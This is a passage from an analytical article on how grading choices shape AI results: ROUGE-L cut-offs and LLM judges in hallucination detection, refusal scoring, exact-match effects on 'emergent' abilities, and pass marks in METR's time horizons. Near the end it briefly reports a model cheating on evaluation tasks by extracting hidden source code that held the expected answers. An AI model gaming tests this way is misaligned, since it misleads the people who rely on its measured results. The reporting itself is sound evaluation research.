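Under ROUGE-L labels and with no examples in the prompt, answer length alone beat all six detectors, averaging an AUROC of 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral. Much of this performance came from ROUGE-L's bias against long answers, since the averages fell to 0.643 and 0.644 under the judge's labels.

Those values are still well above chance, because the answers the judge rejected tended to be longer. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under their judge. They asked for answers of one complete sentence, which may have varied less in length than the briefest possible answers requested in this study.

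Under judge labels, answer length was more competitive with the other detectors when the prompt included examples. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713, second to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the standard deviation of the ten lengths scored 0.751, compared with 0.784 for perplexity, the best detector.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding or removing any facts:

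| Question set | Original | One repeat | Two repeats | Four repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

AUROC rose each time. Repetition can change both the correctness labels and the detector's own scores, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. For example, if the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L, but writing it twice lowers the score to 0.29, just below the cut-off for a correct answer. The paper does not name the detector. Its AUROC before repetition matches perplexity's on NQ-Open and TriviaQA but not on SQuAD, where perplexity scored 0.516.

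Several detectors partly measure answer length. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank at 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly, at 0.44 and 0.63, which is consistent with its score changing less when the correctness labels changed.

Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L is harder to explain. For Mistral, perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length, so longer answers tended to look more certain. ROUGE-L labels most long answers incorrect, so perplexity should have scored poorly. The researchers may have reversed the direction of any detector that did worse than chance. They do not mention doing this, but none of the 216 AUROC values in their full results for individual question sets is below 0.5. Choosing the direction after seeing the labels would make weak detectors look better than they are.

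### How much comes from the cut-off

Replacing ROUGE-L at 0.3 with a judge changes both the grading function and the boundary between right and wrong. The share of Mistral's NQ-Open answers counted as correct rose from 7.8% to 39.0%. If ROUGE-L ranked the answers correctly and 0.3 were just too strict, a lower cut-off would solve the problem.

Janiak and colleagues treated the ROUGE-L score as a detector and calculated its AUROC against the judge's labels, which requires no ROUGE-L cut-off. The AUROC averaged 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. At 0.825, ROUGE-L fails to rank an answer the judge accepted above one it rejected in roughly one pair in six, and changing the cut-off cannot fix this. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the grading function.

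In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three small models and tried every ROUGE-L cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.3. Even with these cut-offs, which were chosen on the same answers used to test them, kappa with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two human graders.

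The low cut-offs also changed the main type of error from wrongly flagging correct answers to missing hallucinations. For Llama's answers, ROUGE-L missed 70 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 15 correct answers. A cut-off of 0.03 would not be sensible for short answers, but many of the answers in this study were long.

These results show that both the cut-off and the function cause errors, but not how much each contributed to the new ranking of detectors. Janiak and colleagues did not score the detectors at other ROUGE-L cut-offs, so it is unclear how much of eRank's fall from 0.765 to 0.638 came from the choice of 0.3. A useful test would be to lower the ROUGE-L cut-off until it passes as many answers as the judge does, then rank the detectors again.

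### Where refusals go

A refusal falls between "correct" and "incorrect", like SimpleQA's "not attempted", so evaluators who use a judge with these categories still have to choose a cut-off.

Janiak and colleagues group refusals with hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector meant for models it was not trained on. Its judge, GPT-4o, uses nearly the same three categories, but the paper groups abstentions with correct answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and leaves abstentions out, although it shares several authors with *CHORD*.

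It can be reasonable to count a refusal as either correct or incorrect. A refusal doesn't help someone who needs an answer, but someone worried about false claims would much prefer it to a false answer. If a question is about something that doesn't exist, declining may be the only right response. On one dataset of such questions, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) scores an answer that admits a lack of knowledge as 1 and an invented answer as 0.

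The choice can reverse a ranking of models. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, while Mistral refused 117 and 230. Janiak and colleagues' figures give these shares of correct answers:

| Refusals count as | Llama, NQ-Open | Mistral, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Mistral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29.2% | 35.8% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
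| Left out | 36.1% | 37.0% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Correct | 48.4% | 39.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

Mistral leads clearly if refusals are wrong, and Llama leads clearly if they are correct. Without the refusals, the two are almost level.

Changing how refusals are scored can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a model gives four correct answers, four wrong answers and two refusals. One detector treats longer answers as more uncertain, so it rates the refusals, which are long apologies, the most uncertain of all. Another treats disagreement between repeated answers as uncertainty, so it rates the refusals the least uncertain, because the model refuses every time. If the refusals are left out, there are 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The length detector rates the wrong answer as more uncertain in 12 of them, and the agreement detector does so in 14. If the refusals are counted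 as wrong, there are 24 pairs, and the length detector orders 20 correctly while the agreement detector still orders 14.

| Refusals count as | Length detector | Agreement detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 20/24 = 0.83 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| Left out | 12/16 = 0.75 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| Correct | 12/24 = 0.50 | 22/24 = 0.92 |

If refusals count as hallucinations, they form eight extra pairs with the four correct answers. The length detector gets all eight right and the agreement detector gets none. If refusals count as correct, they form eight pairs with the wrong answers instead, and the results are reversed. The agreement detector is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it scores lower than the length detector when refusals count as hallucinations.

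The effect could be large in Janiak and colleagues' data. Refusals made up 27% of the Llama answers counted as hallucinations on NQ-Open when the prompt included examples, so a detector's AUROC there is 0.73 times its AUROC on wrong answers plus 0.27 times its AUROC on refusals. A detector that scores 0.70 on wrong answers could score anywhere from 0.51 to 0.78 overall, depending on where it ranks the refusals. Long refusals may also have helped the length baselines, but they cannot explain all of the baselines' success, because length did about as well for Mistral, which rarely refused.

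Comparing a judge with human graders will not reveal this problem if both follow the same rule. Janiak and colleagues' human graders also marked refusals separately, and the researchers then counted them as incorrect. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters agreed closely, but they marked many requests for clarification as incorrect when the written instructions called for "abstained", including all 19 that both had graded. The researchers reviewed 468 replies, recoded 247 as abstentions and replaced their published figures.

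### What detector papers use in 2026

According to Valjakka and colleagues, several detector papers from 2024 used ROUGE-L or text-similarity cut-offs. Several papers from 2026 use LLM judges instead. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and takes yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o. *HALP* (2026), which detects hallucinations in models that process images, uses GPT-4 and reports that GPT-4's judgments matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Deng and colleagues say they use a judge because overlap scores make errors.

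Changing the labels does not always change the result much. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested one detector on 790 questions, using labels from word overlap and from a judge. The judge marked 54.6% of answers correct, compared with 25.9% for word overlap, but the detector's AUROC was only slightly higher with the judge's labels (0.599 versus 0.571), and the confidence intervals overlap. Because the test covered only one detector, it cannot show whether the choice of labels would change how detectors rank.

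Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared several judges on 300 examples. The one it adopted, gpt-oss-20b, accepted a wrong answer or an abstention as correct only once, while the others did so 8 to 21 times. But it also rejected 25 correct answers.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven LLM judges two definitions of a hallucination. The first covers any claim that the reference answer does not support. The second covers only claims that contradict the reference or contain a specific false detail, so it allows true extra facts. On Mistral's answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of 147 correct answers under the first definition and 40 under the second. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the numbers were 28 and 24. Both prompts ask for a 0 or 1, so a paper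 that reports only "labels from an LLM judge" leaves out a choice that can matter as much as a ROUGE-L cut-off.

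## Sudden new abilities: real jumps or all-or-nothing scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can also change the shape of a trend. As language models grew in the early 2020s, some benchmark scores stayed near random guessing through many increases in size and then rose steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring.

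### The first checks

Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. On a test of short sums and multiplications, scores stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while several with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

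Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that scoring long answers by exact match could make gradual progress look sudden. They ran two checks on tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language model tests.

Wei and colleagues first looked at cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. On six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, the loss was already improving among models with up to 27 billion parameters, whose ordinary scores were still close to chance. The jumps remained when they rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, namely BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT (a trained model's rating of how similar two texts are). Several multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps, although they don't require a long answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps.

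### How exact match compounds errors

Exact match is equivalent to a cut-off of 1.0 on the share of an answer's tokens that are right. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Exact match if errors are independent | Possible range if they are not |
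|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

On a 10-token answer, raising per-token accuracy by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points to the exact-match score when accuracy is 50%, but about 9 when it is near 99%. Both gains reduce the average number of wrong tokens by 0.1. The exact-match score therefore barely rises at first and then rises quickly, even if per-token accuracy improves at a constant rate.

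Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. When adding numbers, for example, one carrying mistake can make several digits wrong. If every wrong answer were wrong in all ten tokens, exact match would equal per-token accuracy and the curve would not bend. If errors were spread as evenly as possible across answers, exact match would stay at zero until per-token accuracy passed 0.90. The sharpness of the curve therefore depends on how errors cluster within answers, as well as on answer length.

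Schaeffer and colleagues link this calculation to model size through the cross-entropy loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each correct token is ℓ, the model gives that token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so the chance of getting all L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ). Suppose four models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 1.0, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.032. Their exact-match scores on ten-token answers would be 0.00005, 0.04, 0.37 and 0.73. On a graph, these scores would look like a sudden new ability, although the loss fell by the same factor each time.

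Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. On a 100-question test, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in 1,000 fully correct, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on this test. Raising its per-token accuracy to 0.60 would make correct answers about six times as common, but there is still about a 50% chance that the original and improved models would both score zero. A test would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the original model answers correctly.

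### Tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

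The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. These results are good evidence that the smaller models appeared to have no ability because of the scoring and the small number of test questions. They are weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one and the researchers had no models in between.

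"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applied an existing "emergence score" to BIG-Bench. The score divides the total rise in a model family's results by the typical change from one size to the next. Results of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 score about 54, while 2, 11, 21, 30 and 40 score about 4. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. In Jason Wei's separate hand-labelled list, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

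Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With four options, a correct option with a probability of 0.26 scores 1 if the other three are slightly lower, while one with 0.45 scores 0 if another option has 0.50. The correct option's probability can therefore change gradually without changing the grade, even though the answer is a single token.

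The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench results use these two measures. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could be due to chance, since there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for some noisy curves to look like jumps.

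Their last language-model test used tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. The jumps disappeared when they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities directly.

Their reply to the earlier partial-credit check is weaker. They argue that BLEU and ROUGE also distort progress, and simulations in their appendix show both scores falling quickly as errors increase. BLEU is based on the geometric mean of the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs. If each word is right independently with probability p, these shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, which gives a BLEU score of roughly p^2.5. A model with a per-word accuracy of 0.50 would then score about 0.18 on BLEU, compared with 0.001 on exact match for ten words. BLEU does not rise in proportion to per-word accuracy, but on this calculation it would still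 show that a model with half its words right has some ability.

### Creating a jump with a cut-off

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately in image models. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on a standard set of small photographs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, either 0.003 or 0.004, rose abruptly. Such a jump occurs when many images have similar errors and so cross the cut-off at nearly the same network size.

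In another experiment, networks of increasing size learned to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose gradually with size, but a jump appeared when networks got credit only for classifying every digit in a group correctly. Errors on different digits can reasonably be treated as independent because the images in a group are unrelated, so a network with 80% accuracy on single digits would get every digit right in only about 11% of groups of ten.

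These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models. The paper accepts that language models may have some genuinely emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

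### Tipping points under continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested that stronger claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted benchmark scores against pre-training loss (the average cross-entropy on the training text) rather than model size.

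Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one at the same loss.

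All twelve benchmarks used all-or-nothing scoring, either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but only some had a flat start, so this scoring does not always produce one. To test whether it had caused the flat start on MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The tipping point remained on both measures.

The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. For a question with four options, this version of the score adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives 0.70 to a random option and 0.10 to each of the others scores 0.12 when that option is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.02. If this second model became less confident,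 its Brier score could improve from 1.02 to 0.75 while its accuracy stayed at 25%.

This objection could also apply to the LaMDA result. A smooth improvement in the Brier score shows growing ability only if the score is better than uninformed guessing. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss fell for the incorrect options as well as the correct one as LaMDA grew, because the larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose.

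Du and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the two exams. They did not report continuous measures for the mathematics problems, which require several correct steps, so compounding across steps could still explain the flat start. Scores rose gradually after the tipping point, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

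### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024) offer an explanation for the flat start, in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Pythia families, with a continuous score based on the correct option's share of the probability. Performance still rose sharply on MMLU and multiple-choice arithmetic, but the curve for questions in Persian became smooth.

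They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again, while performance on the hardest questions got worse before it improved. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved until both groups were improving.

One hard question asks which way the second law of thermodynamics says heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would have been correct if the question had said "does". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse on this question than one that guesses.

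Sorting the questions by difficulty may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the average score of the same smaller models whose trends they then plotted. If mid-sized models made confident but random guesses, the questions they happened to guess right would tend to land in the easy groups and the ones they guessed wrong in the hard groups. However, the same procedure did not produce the pattern on three benchmarks without jumps, so sorting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

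Wu and Lo also argue that token edit distance is a poor measure of progress. On a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble words, edit distance scores improved at first and then levelled off, although exact match scores jumped. Edit distance also barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. This evidence covers only one task, and their alternative measure also tracked exact match poorly.

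Arithmetic has a similar problem. If each digit is a token, 9,999 is five edits from 10,000 but differs from it by only one, while 1,392 is one edit from 7,392 but differs from it by 6,000. A model could also reduce its edit distance by learning how many digits a sum usually has, without getting better at adding. The above-chance exact-match scores of the smaller GPT-3 models are therefore better evidence of early ability than their smooth edit-distance curve.

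### Training runs that split into two groups

Most studies of scale train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size, using different random seeds, which change a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed.

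An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 51.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump, but where it appeared would depend partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in their addition experiments. The most common score rose abruptly, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible.

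To check whether exact match had created the two groups, they switched to a continuous error score. They took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged these values across problems. The two groups remained, and because this score does not multiply probabilities together, the compounding in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument cannot explain the split.

They also used two larger models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, some copies of the smaller model scored near 0% and others 25% or more. These copies also split into groups on the continuous loss, and a statistical test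 rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). All copies of the larger model scored around or above 25%.

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model scoring near zero was not producing valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between copies that had learned the answer format and copies that had not. That difference in behaviour is real, but it isn't evidence that models suddenly acquire knowledge of all 57 MMLU subjects.

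### A formal link between cut-offs and scale

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence in Language Models* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves that a thresholded score can jump without a jump in the underlying confidence. It also calculates how the threshold affects the scale at which an ability seems to appear.

Suppose a model of scale λ is wrong with probability at most a/λ^α, where a and α are positive constants. Its chance of being right is sure to reach a cut-off τ once a/λ^α is no more than 1 − τ, which happens at

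λ = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

With a = 1 and α = 0.5, this scale is 4 for a cut-off of 0.5, 100 for 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. Two researchers could therefore conclude that the same ability appears at very different model sizes just because they chose different cut-offs.

Requiring several parts of an answer to be right raises the scale further. If an answer has k parts, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most k times the chance that a single part is wrong. Using this bound multiplies the scale in the formula by k^(1/α), which is 16 for four parts when α = 0.5. Unlike p^L, the bound holds even if errors are not independent.

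Alpay and Alakkad also tested a panel of weak to mid-range current language models on problems with multi-part answers that a program could check. The exact score stayed near zero until a single model crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. The result fits the theory, but one model's success is weak evidence, and models in a panel can differ in much more than scale.

### Where the findings conflict

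Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. Havlík calls an ability emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple parts and nobody can derive it from their individual behaviour. An ability could meet that definition even if it improved gradually, so changing the scoring rule could not settle whether it is emergent.

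Most of the results on sudden jumps are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues show that exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, and that it probably did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. None of the later studies refutes this. But Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo both found sharp changes on MMLU using continuous measures and different sets of models, which contradicts the claim that the choice of metric explains every jump.

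The arithmetic results that look contradictory come from different tests. Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 write out its answers and graded them by edit distance, while Wu and Lo had 56 models choose between options and scored them using probabilities. Nobody has shown both results with the same models and the same arithmetic questions.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. That is harder to reconcile with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that copies of one model could split into two groups by MMLU score even though their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. The split may be specific to models that are relearning an answer format after a partial reset. If it also occurs in full training runs, pre-training loss would predict the chance of success better than it would predict the result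 of any one run.

A smooth underlying measure does not guarantee a useful forecast. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, and predicted MMLU's later rise better than a standard method did. But they decided which models to leave out after locating the jump by eye in the full data. They also chose curve shapes to suit the pattern they had already seen, and more flexible curves predicted badly.

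Even a jump that comes entirely from compounding can matter in practice. If a harmful task requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of completing the task from 35% to 90%, assuming independent errors. Someone tracking only completed tasks would see little change while step accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70, because the success rate would still be below 3%. Tracking step accuracy as well would give earlier warning, if it reflects the ability itself and not just a better answer format.

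## METR's time horizons: where a task score becomes a success

A prominent measure of AI progress also depends on turning scores into passes and failures. METR, a research non-profit, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

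METR's result depends on what score counts as a success, which is a cut-off in the sense used so far. It also depends on the success rate, usually 50% or 80%, at which METR reads the horizon.

### The human pass mark

The original test had 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds. The 97 tasks from HCAST are mostly software problems that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. A program scores every attempt. The SWAA tasks and many of the HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail. The others have graded scores, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance.

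For HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that METR gave to the people it timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who reached the target. With a lower target, models would pass more often, but people would also finish sooner, so METR would rate the task as shorter. These two effects would partly offset each other.

RE-Bench instead gave participants eight hours to get the highest score they could, so every task has a length of eight hours. The pass mark is the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Lowering this mark would raise the models' pass rates without shortening the tasks. An average is also a demanding standard, since about half of the experts' own runs would miss it if their scores were spread evenly around it. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

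RE-Bench scores have no obvious pass mark. One task's score depends on how long a program takes to run, and another's is the percentage of 175 programming-contest problems solved. A solution slightly below the human average is nearly as useful as one slightly above it, but only the one above counts as a success.

### From passes to a horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

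p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

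horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is a quarter of h when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

A model's 50% time horizon reflects which tasks it can do as well as how reliably it does them, so it doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

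### Keeping the graded scores

Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of the pass marks by fitting the curve to the graded scores instead. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about 50 minutes in the published result to nearly two hours. They used a slightly different version of the analysis for this check, so the pass marks may not explain the whole difference.

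METR's researchers think that graded scoring captures more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates the horizons of recent models. They argue that on most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. Suppose the pass mark on an eight-hour task is 0.8 and a model scores 0.5 on every attempt. Its pass rate is zero, but the graded fit counts it as halfway to complete success. If all eight-hour tasks were like this one, the model could get a horizon of about eight hours without ever matching human performance.

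This is a good reason not to read the two-hour figure as the length of task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches people half the time. But the argument depends on where the pass marks lie. If a task's pass mark were 0.3, a model that always scored 0.4 would pass every time, and graded scoring would understate its success. Graded scoring measures how much of the available score the model gets, while pass marks measure how often it reaches human level.

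Kwa and colleagues also expect graded scoring to make progress look too fast, because longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores. Newer models would gain from partial credit on long tasks, while older models failed most of those tasks, so their horizons depend mainly on short tasks that rarely offer any. This concern is reasonable, but pass marks can distort the timing too. They give a model no credit while it improves below the human average, then a lot of credit when it crosses. The average pass rates of five models show how differently the two collections can behave:

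| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to OpenAI's o3, the pass rate rose by 7 percentage points on HCAST and by 36 on RE-Bench. The order of the first three models on RE-Bench means little because, with eight runs on each of seven tasks, their pass rates amount to about six, four and two successes out of 56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate of 4% also can't show whether it was close to the human average or far below it, as graded scores could.

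The RE-Bench jump does not explain all of o3's success. o3's horizon was above the long-run trend with pass marks, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was also above the trend with graded scores.

### Why a few tasks moved Claude Opus 4.6

A larger example comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By then METR had expanded its suite to 228 tasks, of which 34 were public, including all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

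The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. These are the pass rates on the four RE-Bench tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, did not always pass:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 to be a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

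METR checked whether Opus 4.6 might have seen these tasks in training, and it considers the scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a result.

The jumps in pass rates could still come from modest improvements in the underlying scores. Take the Rust task, where the score is the percentage of 175 problems solved, and suppose that the human average is 34.5 problems. Suppose also that a model's result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 problems:

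| Problems solved on average | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 20 | almost 0% |
| 30 | 1% |
| 33 | 23% |
| 36 | 77% |
| 38 | 96% |

In this invented case, improving from 20 problems to 30 (50%) hardly affects the pass rate, while improving from 33 to 38 (15%) raises it from 23% to 96%. A small improvement changes the pass rate most when a model's results vary little between runs and its average is close to the pass mark.

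The published pass rates don't show whether this happened to Opus 4.6, because a model that barely beat the human average on every run would get 100%, as would one that did far better. METR makes its analysis code and raw data public, but does not specify on its time-horizon page whether the data include graded scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data using a pass or fail for each run. Graded scores listed beside the pass marks would show how large the improvement on these four tasks was.

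Small differences in pass rates can change the horizon a lot because the curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes means a predicted success rate of 48% on eight-hour tasks, and a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes means 56%.

There are also few long tasks to constrain the curve. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths it considers most relevant, and notes that passing one or two more of them would raise a model's horizon significantly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not for the choice of pass marks.

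Other rules about what counts as a success can matter as much as the pass mark. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

### Reading the curve at 50% or 80%

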